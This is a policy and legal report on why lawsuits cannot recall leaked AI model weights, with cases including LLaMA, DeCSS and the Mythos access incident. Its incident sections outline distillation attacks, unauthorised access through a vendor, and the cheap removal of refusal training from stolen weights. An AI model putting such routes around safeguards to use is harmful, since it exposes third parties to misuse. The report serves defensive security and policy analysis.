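# Why lawsuits cannot recall leaked AI model weights, and whether law should require security instead

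## Model weights, leaks and the argument in outline

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of computer files. The files consist almost entirely of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one step of the model's calculation feeds into the next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks its developer wants. The weights then hold everything the model has learned. Competent engineers can write the rest of the working system, a fairly short program that combines the weights with the user's input in the right order.

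Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A customer of such a "hosted" model sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without holding the files. But the files are easy to copy, and someone who breaks into the servers or already works for the developer may take a complete model. The question is whether existing legal remedies for stolen business information would be enough in that case.

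A thief who copies model weights has a finished model, whereas one who steals the drawings for a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the furnaces and hire people who know how to cast a turbine blade, and may fail at any of these steps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, describes weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment. The thief does need computers with enough memory to run the model, which for a large one means a rack of expensive chips. But cloud companies rent those by the hour, and running a model costs a tiny fraction of what training it did.

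Copying takes very little time. Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

- 1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- at 10 gigabits per second: 800 seconds, about 13 minutes
- at 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours

Some developers store two bytes per weight, which doubles the transfer times. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. If the developer had capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, transferring a terabyte would take a little over nine days, and someone might notice. The cap only helps if it is set before the theft begins. Every later copy is as easy to make as the first, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know about the theft.

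### Four events that people call leaks

In this report, a leak is any loss of exclusive possession of the weights against the owner's will, whether through theft, an insider's disclosure or a mistake. Journalists also use the word for events with quite different consequences.

One is deliberate release, in which some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models have "no undo button", since anyone can copy and pass on the files indefinitely. Licence terms do little to change this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly turned up in Chinese military work. An open release and a leak look much alike after the fact, but a developer that plans a release chooses which model to publish and can test it first, while a thief takes whatever is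 on the server. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, conclude that stolen weights carry the risks of open-weight models, possibly without any mitigations.

In distillation, an outsider puts many questions to a hosted model and trains a second model on the answers. Unlike a leak, this produces a model with different weights, and the original stays on the developer's servers. In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer that spots such a campaign can block the accounts to limit how much the imitator learns, but it cannot take back the answers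 already given.

The remaining case is unauthorised use of a hosted model. Criminals steal a company's login credentials and resell its access to AI models, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports findings from Google's security teams that some victims incurred fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Revoking the access stops further losses.

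The best-known case of unauthorised use shows why the distinction matters. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave about 40 companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of how a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

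The group had found a way to send questions to a model that was still running on machines someone else controlled. Despite the headline, this was not a leak of weights, and nobody reported that the group had taken the files. Anthropic could end the access by cancelling credentials, closing the vendor's connection or, at worst, taking the model offline. But it had to know of the problem first, which depends on good monitoring, and the group still had access when the story appeared.

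If the same people had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had nothing to turn off. Recalling the weights would mean ending every unauthorised holder's ability to use them. Getting a website to delete the files achieves much less, because everyone who has already downloaded them still has a copy. *AI Security Priorities* discusses hardware that engineers have proposed to keep weights locked even from someone with access to the machine, but a developer would have to install it before the theft.

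### What the law protects, and who else can get hurt

Unpublished model weights are a natural candidate for trade secret protection. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. This includes theft by a burglar, disclosure by a bribed employee, and use by a rival who knows the files were wrongfully obtained. Working out a secret independently is lawful, and so is reverse engineering an honestly bought product. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, defines a trade secret in nearly the same terms, and both laws treat the secret's owner as the injured party.

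When the weights of most models leak, the developer suffers most of the harm. If someone steals a model that writes advertising copy, the developer loses sales and the public loses very little. A hazardous model is one whose misuse could cause mass harm to third parties, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A leak of its weights can do external harm, meaning harm to people who never owned the weights.

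Mythos is a reasonable example. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anyone who got a list like Mozilla's before the vulnerabilities were patched could use it to attack the browser. At the time, Sam Altman, who runs the rival developer OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", and David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he was unsure how much of the danger was hype. The Firefox figure is harder to dismiss because it came from Mozilla, which had to patch the vulnerabilities.

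Hosted models usually come with safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional ones because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Few of these safeguards would still work after a theft. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they would not come with the stolen files. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. That training is part of the weights, but Özcan and colleagues report that anyone who holds them can undo it with minimal cost and effort. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the thief could then redistribute the stripped model at scale.

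### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked in other ways, as when Meta's LLaMA weights spread in 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Thefts may also have stayed secret, since an intelligence service that had copied a leading model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know or might prefer not to say. Lindner thought it likely that China had already gained access to Mythos, given that a Discord group had. Lindner inferred this from how weak the defences looked, and cited no evidence of an actual theft.

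The closest thing to a counterexample since then is a pair of breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. The company disclosed that intruders had got in twice in October 2026, once with stolen internal credentials and once through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found the earlier breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached.

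At least some weights have probably escaped their owners' control through a break-in, and the company has said so publicly. Calling this the theft of a frontier model would be an overstatement. Fireworks has not described what the unfinished models could do, and some may have been adaptations of files that anyone could already download, since part of its business is serving open-weight models. Neither account mentions copies in circulation. The incident does suggest that weights are exposed in more places than the headquarters of the large developers, and the Mythos group also gained access through a vendor.

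With so few cases, the argument about leaked weights has to rest mostly on how files, courts and thieves behave in general.

### The argument

It runs as follows.

1. Once copies of the weights have spread, nobody can retrieve them all.
2. Court orders act on people. They do nothing to a file whose holder the court cannot identify or reach.
3. Damages in a trade-secret case follow the owner's loss or the taker's gain, and leave out external harm.
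4. The takers who could do the most harm, such as foreign intelligence services and organised criminals, are the hardest to deter with a lawsuit.
5. So the protection of a hazardous model has to come before the leak.
6. So the law should require that protection, through a security duty that applies before any leak and whether or not anyone sues.

A lawsuit could do some good after a leak by stopping the use of the copies, compensating the people harmed, or deterring future thieves. According to the opening premises, it cannot do enough of any of these when the model is hazardous. Those premises fit some leaks far better than others. Suppose that an engineer takes a model to a competitor in the same city, and the competitor keeps it to itself. The only holder of the leaked copy then has a known address and money in the bank. A court can order the competitor to delete the files and send an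 expert to check, which amounts to a recall if no other copy exists. The argument is strongest when the weights are on a public file-sharing network or with a foreign state.

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, and they report that the gap has narrowed since. For many models, a theft therefore seems only to bring forward what would soon have been free to download, which is a good reason not to demand extraordinary security for all of them. The delay matters more when a model is hazardous. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that firms like Mozilla could patch their software before attackers had the same tool, and a leak in the first week would have wiped out that head start, even if many equivalents appeared a year later.

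The claim that protection must come early also assumes that protection can work. RAND, a research institute, grades the security of weights on five levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Protection can plausibly work against ordinary criminals, but *AI Security Priorities* counts defence against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field.

Even if all of this is true, the argument for a legal security duty needs another premise, which is that developers left to themselves would protect hazardous models too little. The need for protection before a leak does not show whether developers would provide it voluntarily. They already have strong reasons to do so, since the weights are the most valuable thing they own.

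To illustrate that premise with invented figures, suppose a security measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a leak by five percentage points. If a leak would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves it $50 million on average, so a developer that considers only its own finances will decline it. If the leak would also do $10 billion of harm to others, the measure saves everyone together $550 million on average, and society is worse off without it. But if the developer's own loss were $5 billion, the measure would save it $250 million on average, and it would buy the measure even if no law required it. Someone can therefore accept the case for early protection and still reject a legal duty to secure the weights, either because they think developers already stand to lose enough or because they think making developers compensate victims would correct the underspending at lower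 cost than a rule.

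## What a court can order after a leak, and whom it binds

An American developer whose weights had leaked would most likely sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and would first have to show that the weights were a trade secret. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the law blog Written Description, says that model weights are "potentially" trade secrets. It notes that OpenAI has published the weights of an open model but kept those of its other ChatGPT models private, as a company would with a secret.

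If the developer gets past that point, its remedies are in section 1836 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Civil proceedings*. A judge can issue an injunction, order someone to take protective steps, send officers to seize property without warning, or award money. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, which could matter if a developer preferred to keep quiet about losing a hazardous model.

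### Injunctions and protective steps

Someone who disobeys an injunction risks fines or jail for contempt of court. Under the Act, a judge can forbid threatened as well as actual misappropriation, so the owner can seek an injunction before the taker runs the model. The judge cannot use the injunction to stop an employee from taking a new job, and can attach conditions to the job only on evidence of a threat, not merely because the employee knows a secret. That restriction matters a good deal for customer lists and recipes but little for weights, because no engineer can memorize a trillion numbers.

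The judge can also order "affirmative actions" to protect the secret. This is the closest remedy in the Act to a recall. For weights, it could mean handing over a drive, deleting the copy in a cloud account, naming everyone who received the file and letting an expert inspect the machines.

A trial can take years, so the orders that matter most are those a court can make before it. *Intellectual Property Violations and China* (Hickey, Hart and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Congress, sets out the test for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is going on. The owner must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. A temporary restraining order is faster. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if the owner shows that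 immediate and irreparable injury will otherwise follow, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

The public-interest part of the test gives a judge a reason to consider harm to people outside the case. The owner of a hazardous model could argue that strangers will suffer cyberattacks if the defendant keeps the file. That argument should make the order easier to get, but the order would not bind any more people.

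In exceptional circumstances, the judge can let the taker keep using the secret in exchange for a royalty. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its report *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), did not want to encourage this and preferred remedies that stop the use. Damages can compensate the owner but do not remove any copies.

### Seizure without notice

The Act's most drastic remedy is a seizure that the judge approves after hearing only the owner. Federal officers take the laptop or drive and hand it to the court, which must keep it off any network until a hearing, normally within seven days. The committee expected judges to use this against defendants who were about to flee the country or pass the secret on. It thought a seizure might have limited the damage from a 2006 theft of know-how about DuPont's Kevlar fibre, a case that involved significant destruction of evidence.

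Before ordering a seizure, the judge must find that:

1. an ordinary order would not work, because the target would evade or ignore it;
2. immediate and irreparable injury will occur without the seizure;
3. refusing would harm the owner more than a seizure would harm the target's legitimate interests, and substantially more than it would harm third parties;
4. the owner is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the target used, or conspired to use, improper means to take it;
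5. the target has actual possession of the secret and of the property in question;
6. the application describes that property and, as far as is reasonable, gives its location;
7. the target would destroy, move or hide the property after a warning;
8. the owner has not publicised the request.

A case against an employee with a stolen copy on a laptop at home could meet all eight requirements. Once there are many copies and their holders are unknown, the requirements about possession, location and concealment each become close to impossible to meet.

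To show actual possession, the owner must identify someone who has the file on a device that officers can seize. An owner who knows only that a thousand people have downloaded the weights cannot do this. Even if the owner knows who the thief is, seizure may be unavailable when the copy is on a rented server. The committee explained that the possession requirement protects server operators and internet providers, since the thief does not possess their machines. A judge could still order the operator not to disclose the file.

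The location requirement is somewhat flexible, but officers need a physical place to go. The owner of a file on a public network usually has only a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An IP address may lead to a household of four, a company that sells anonymous connections, or another country.

To meet the concealment requirement, the owner needs specific facts showing that this target would hide or move the files, which is hard to show about a stranger. The remedy is also meant to catch copies before they move, so it is too late for files that have been on a file-sharing network for a week.

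Even if investigators identify a downloader, officers may be unable to seize the copy. According to the committee, the improper-means requirement prevents officers from seizing anything from a person who knows that a secret was stolen but took no part in stealing it. A downloader who gave their name and address and admitted knowing where the weights came from could apparently keep their laptop until the owner obtained an ordinary court order. An accomplice who receives a copy from the thief does not get this protection.

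Judges have been cautious about ordering ex parte seizure, even for secrets that are much easier to locate than leaked weights. Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder (2026), in *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings*, describe the remedy as "sparingly sought and rarely granted" in the first ten years of the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

### Strangers who receive a copy

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else in active concert or participation with those people. Each of them must have actual notice of the order. If the defendant asks a friend who knows about the order to hide the drive, the friend must obey the order too. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite v. Staff* in 1930 that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", and the order does not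 bind someone who downloaded the same file independently, because that person is not acting in concert with anyone it covers.

The owner would therefore have to sue the independent downloader separately and prove misappropriation again. Congress took its definition of misappropriation from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under that definition, a later recipient is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret by improper means. *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation* (Rowe, 2007) collects cases on what "reason to know" means. Recipients cannot protect themselves by ignoring warning signs. Confidentiality labels on the material count against them, and a letter from the owner can give them the required knowledge even after they have the file. Most people who download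 something advertised as the stolen weights of a famous closed model would probably have reason to know, but someone who receives the same weights under a new name, inside a free app, might not.

A bigger difficulty for the owner is that the secret may no longer exist. Generally known information cannot be a trade secret, and courts have disagreed about whether posting information on the internet makes it generally known. Rowe describes a case in a California federal court in which a former member of the Church of Scientology had posted the church's writings online. The court first held that the writings had become generally available and lost their protection. It later ruled that it had to consider the circumstances of the posting, the owner's interests and the rights of innocent people who found the material, and it granted a preliminary injunction.

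In *United States v. Genovese* (2005), a criminal case about Microsoft source code that the defendant had offered for sale online, the judge ruled that a secret can survive an illicit release if it does not become generally known. The defendant's sale of the code suggested that it was still valuable and not generally known. But in a case about DVD-unlocking software, a California appeals court worried that protecting a widely published secret could make the general public liable just for passing it on.

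Rowe proposed that courts first consider how long the material was online and how fast the owner reacted, then how far it spread, and only then what the recipient had reason to know. More than about 24 to 48 hours online would make the owner's position much weaker. Rowe expected very few secrets to pass the test.

As leaked weights spread, the owner's legal claim against strangers who hold copies weakens, and so does the chance of finding those people. If the owner proves that thousands of people have the file, each of them can argue in defence that the weights are no longer secret. The original thief cannot use this defence, because courts do not let wrongdoers rely on their own publication of a secret.

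### Holders in other countries

Under section 1837, the Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago applied this section to a private lawsuit and allowed damages for a Chinese company's sales around the world because the company had marketed the products in the United States.

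A foreign hacker who copies weights from a server in Virginia very likely meets the condition. A student in Jakarta who gets the file from another student in Manila is much less likely to meet it, unless the original break-in counts as an act in furtherance of what the Jakarta student did.

Even when a statute covers someone's conduct, a court also needs power over that person, called personal jurisdiction. Hickey and colleagues explain that the defendant must have meaningful contacts of their own with the place where the court sits, and that harming someone who lives there is not enough. In *Parker v. Winwood*, an appeals court released a British musician from a copyright suit in Tennessee. The record had been sold across the United States, but nobody had shown that the musician aimed its distribution at Tennessee. In a federal trade-secret case, a judge may be able to count contacts with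 the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction. That helps against the hacker, but it may not help against the student, who has perhaps never dealt with anyone in America.

Foreign governments and their agencies, intelligence services included, also have immunity from most civil suits, subject to exceptions.

Foreign companies with business in the United States are more exposed. Hickey and colleagues report a 2018 verdict against Elec-Tech, a Chinese company whose chairman had paid an employee of the lighting firm Lumileds to steal its secrets. The employee copied thousands of files to a portable drive and moved to China. A California jury awarded Lumileds $66 million. An American court can take money from a company that has assets or customers within its reach. Getting files off computers in China requires the company's cooperation or the help of a Chinese court, where the owner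 of the secrets can sometimes sue directly.

### Why owners send copyright notices instead

The websites that host leaked files are much easier to find than the people who download them. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives copyright owners a quick way to deal with hosts. Without going to a judge, the owner sends the host a notice identifying the work and the location of the copy. If the host removes the copy promptly, it does not have to pay damages for its user's infringement. Loren (2011) writes that this protection gives hosts a strong incentive to comply automatically, and that people abuse the procedure to silence critics. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

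Trade-secret law has no takedown procedure like copyright's, so an owner needs a court order to force a website to remove a secret. The website may have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, so it does not block copyright claims. But Congress wrote into the Defend Trade Secrets Act that it does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other Acts.

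A federal court in Massachusetts held that Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, was immune from a trade-secret claim brought by a company called Craft Beer Stellar. The court read the Defend Trade Secrets Act together with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to Proskauer's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Claims Subject to CDA Section 230 Immunity* (2018). Wilson Sonsini, in *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?*, found no other court that had addressed the statutory wording.

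I would be wrong to treat one trial court's ruling as settled law, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's expectation that judges could order a server operator not to disclose a stolen secret. Until higher courts decide, a developer cannot count on the Act to force an unwilling host to act.

Developers use copyright notices to get leaked weights removed, although it is uncertain whether anyone owns a copyright in weights. US copyright covers works of human authorship, and an automated calculation sets each weight. A developer could reply that its engineers chose the training data and the design of the model, but no engineer decided, or could have predicted, the value of any single weight. The developer could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright does protect. A host that receives a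 notice has little reason to examine these arguments, because removing the file is the safe choice. The notice is less effective if the user files a counter-notice, because the developer must then sue on the doubtful copyright or see the file return. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that a file infringes can also be liable for damages.

Rowe's *Introducing A Take-Down for Trade Secrets on the Internet* (2007) proposes that Congress create a takedown procedure like the one for copyright. It would disable access to a posted secret from the time the owner discovers the posting until a court rules. Rowe argues that court orders are too expensive and too slow for the internet. Owners also have reason to avoid them, according to *Proposing A Mechanism for Removing Trade Secrets from the Internet*, because they fear that a lawsuit will provoke more discussion or disclosure of the secret.

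The main objection is that companies could abuse such notices to suppress embarrassing documents. A host can compare a pirated film with the original, but it cannot tell from a notice whether a document was ever secret or whether its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Rowe's article discusses the free-speech questions. Leaked weights are an easier case than most, since nobody needs them to criticise a company. A takedown could save valuable hours if the file is on one website and few people have found it, but it would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

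### Recall in Europe and model deletion in America

The EU Trade Secrets Directive goes further on paper. A court can order infringing goods to be recalled from the market, destroyed, or altered so that they no longer infringe. Infringing goods are those that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed secret. A court can also order any electronic file containing the secret, such as a copy of leaked weights, to be destroyed or delivered to the owner.

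Recall in this sense works for a product with a supply chain. If a manufacturer built stolen weights into a household robot, a court could order it to pull the robots from the shops. But the order is made against an infringer, and a later recipient counts as an infringer only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the secret came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The court must also consider whether the order is proportionate. Someone who copied the weights from an anonymous source has no supplier who could pass on a recall.

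American regulators have a remedy that sounds even closer, called "model deletion". In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces it to a 2019 order by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against Cambridge Analytica. The company had harvested personal information from Facebook users and trained advertising algorithms on it. The commission ordered the company to delete the data and anything derived from it, including the algorithms. Similar orders followed against the photo-storage company Everalbum, which had trained face recognition on its users' photos, and against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. Wilf-Townsend found that no court had yet addressed the remedy itself.

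These companies had built their own models with data they should not have used. Wilf-Townsend objects that the commission's wording could force a company to destroy an entire model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful. That objection is weak when someone has stolen a complete model, because every number in the file came from the owner. It applies again if the thief trains the stolen model further, or uses its answers to train a new one, and a judge has to decide how much of the result to destroy.

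In each of these cases the commission knew which company had the model. Neither a deletion order nor the European directive gives anyone a way to find out who has a leaked copy.

### One laptop and a thousand downloads

Suppose an employee copies a one-terabyte model to a laptop on Friday evening, and the developer's security team notices on Saturday. The developer's lawyers ask for a temporary restraining order that weekend. The judge orders the employee to hand over the laptop without opening or changing anything on it, to list every other copy, and to stay away from any cloud account that might hold one.

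Judges have made similar orders in ordinary trade-secret cases. In *Magnesita v. Mishra* (2017), a federal court in Indiana ordered the seizure of an employee's personal laptop under Rule 65, without using the Act's special procedure. The judge explained that "Rule 65 did the trick" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2018). In *Brunswick Rail v. Sultanov*, a California court refused a seizure but ordered the defendant to deliver a laptop and a phone to the court, and ordered Google and Rackspace to preserve data in the relevant accounts (Orrick, *Courts Still Heavily Favor Rule 65 TROs Over DTSA Ex Parte Seizures*, 2017). Seizures are therefore rare partly because milder orders work.

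Whether the order amounts to a recall depends on what the employee did before it arrived. Uploading a terabyte over a home connection at 20 megabits per second takes more than four and a half days, so a weekend is probably too short. Copying it to an external drive at 100 megabytes per second takes under three hours. An expert can examine the laptop for traces of other drives, though a careful thief may have removed them. The court mostly relies on the fact that the employee has a job, a home and a lot to lose by lying to a judge. If the expert finds nothing and the employee is telling the truth, deleting the copy on the laptop ends the leak.

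Now suppose that the employee had put the weights on a public torrent and a thousand anonymous people had downloaded them. In a torrent, users' computers send pieces of the file directly to one another, so no central server has to hold it. The developer could sue unnamed defendants and ask the judge for permission to demand subscribers' names from American internet providers. This would identify some downloaders, and many of them would delete the file. But others would be abroad or behind anonymous connections, and any of them could restart the torrent.

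The chance of eliminating every copy falls quickly as the number of holders grows. Suppose that for each holder, independently, there is a 95% chance that the court finds them and they delete all their copies. The chance that no copy survives is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of holders. The table also shows the results for a 99% chance per holder. Both percentages are invented and generous to the court.

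| Separate holders | Chance of full recall at 95% each | Chance of full recall at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.004% |

Real holders are not independent. Ten people at one company may all obey the same order, in which case they behave more like one holder. Who holds the weights can also matter more than how many people do. If the only holder is a foreign intelligence service, the chance of recall is close to zero.

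Court orders therefore do nothing about copies shared by torrent or held by an intelligence service, because the court cannot identify or reach the holders. An order may still recover the copy on the laptop, whose holder the court can identify and reach. Many leaks could begin somewhere in between, for instance in a private chat group of a dozen people. Rowe points out that members of a closed network are easier to enjoin because someone knows who they are. If the developer had a 95% chance of recovering the file from each member, it would have a 54% chance of recovering all twelve copies, provided that it reached the members before any of them shared the file.

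## Three leaks and what takedown notices achieved

Three well-documented leaks show how fast a file spreads and how much of it an owner can remove. In 1999 a program for unlocking DVDs spread across the web while the film industry tried to stop it. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on a torrent, and in 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. All three owners persuaded some websites to remove the material, but none recovered every copy.

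### DeCSS, 1999 to 2004

Film companies scramble the films on DVDs with a system called CSS, so that only licensed players can show them. Their licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association, gave each manufacturer its own key and made them all promise secrecy. In 1999 an anonymous programmer worked out the system by taking apart a licensed software player. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, used the results to write DeCSS, a small program that unscrambles the films. CSS was weak, and according to Eaton-Salners (2004), in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, someone could have broken it without ever seeing a key.

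The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), an opinion in the lawsuit that followed, contains an unusually detailed record of the spread. DeCSS appeared online on 6 October 1999, and its source code, which programmers can read and edit, followed about three weeks later. People already wanted such a program, because apparently nobody had a licence to make DVD drives for Linux, a free operating system, and Linux users could not watch DVDs on their own computers. In July, in a discussion of some earlier decoding code, a user of the website Slashdot had urged others to download that code and "get it spread around as widely as possible".

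The film industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies, demanding that they remove the program. About 25 of the 66 sites (38%) came down. Johansen's own site dropped the program around 8 November, but a link to it was back about a month later.

The association sued on 27 December, 82 days after DeCSS first appeared, and named the operator of every offending site it could identify. It told the court that at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries had carried the program or a link to it, and that about 93 still did. These figures mix copies with links, cover only the pages the association had found, and leave out everyone who had downloaded the program without posting it.

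The lawsuit led people to make more copies. People came to the courthouse the next day to hand out diskettes that supposedly contained the code. Others printed parts of it on T-shirts or held contests for the best way to distribute it, and some defendants refused to take their copies down. Eaton-Salners adds that the code appeared in poems and songs, and that *Wired* magazine printed a version only a few lines long. A Google search for DeCSS found over 100,000 results when the trial court issued its injunction and over 225,000 in March 2004. Many of those pages must have been news and argument about the case, so the increase is better evidence that DeCSS became well known than that more people copied it.

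In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. The judge reasoned that refusing the order would encourage thieves to post stolen secrets "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible", since that would destroy the owner's rights. The judge also thought that removing the program would barely harm the defendants, while the association could lose its secret permanently if the program stayed up.

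The California Supreme Court then considered a free-speech question in the case and sent it back to the Court of Appeal. In February 2004 the Court of Appeal lifted the injunction against Andrew Bunner, the only defendant who had contested it. The association had no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program. By the time it sued, the people most interested in DeCSS could already get it, so an order against more disclosure would not have prevented further harm. The court accepted that a secret could survive an obscure or brief posting.

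The trial judge was right about the incentive, and the appeal court's ruling only partly removed it. The original thief can still owe damages, but the court agreed with an earlier federal judge that an anonymous or penniless poster can destroy a secret and leave nobody to hold liable. The appeal court had the better argument about what an injunction could still achieve. The association seems to have reached a similar view, because it had asked to drop its case a month before the ruling.

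### LLaMA, 2023

Of the three leaks, only LLaMA involved model weights. Meta announced the models, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and let researchers approved case by case download them for noncommercial use. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan about a week later, on a Friday, and spread quickly. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from Saturday 4 March by a user who had finished the download and was running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available on a single high-end gaming card.

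Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it stood by its decision to share the models with researchers. It also began asking websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, posted a notice about one such request and warned users not to upload the weights. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, but the notice's reference to a "published model" and Delangue's position suggest that it came from Hugging Face.

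Programmers use the website GitHub to store and share code. Each project has its own folder, called a repository, and other users can make copies, called forks, which GitHub links to the original in a network. A company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared. The published copy of Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) lists one repository, llama-dl. The sender stated that it had reviewed a sample of the forks and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub accepted that statement as grounds to act against all 403.

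In 1999, the film industry's 66 letters had removed about 25 sites. Meta's notice removed far more, 403 repositories, because GitHub hosted them all and had a record of which ones were copies of which. But the repositories may not have contained copies of LLaMA. The name llama-dl suggests a tool for downloading the weights from somewhere else. If so, the notice removed copies of the tool but not the weights.

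The torrent had no operator who could comply with a notice. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the full model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and thought Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what safeguards had applied, and what Meta had done since to track the copies, including any takedown notices. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

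Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported within days of the leak that Meta had said it would not give up its open approach to research. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download, with few restrictions on commercial use. From then on it had little reason to pursue people who held the older and weaker model. The LLaMA leak shows how fast weights can travel, but it is poor evidence of how many copies a determined owner could eliminate, because Meta made only a moderate effort for a few weeks.

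### Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic had a much stronger reason to want its material back. Claude Code is one of its most popular products, and part of the product's value lies in the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions and lets it use other programs. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the complete source code, nearly 2,000 files, on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed, and within hours copies had spread across GitHub.

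Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that it did not expose Claude's weights either. An early version of Claude Code had revealed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. In March 2025, GitHub applied a takedown notice from Anthropic (2025) to a network of 438 repositories.

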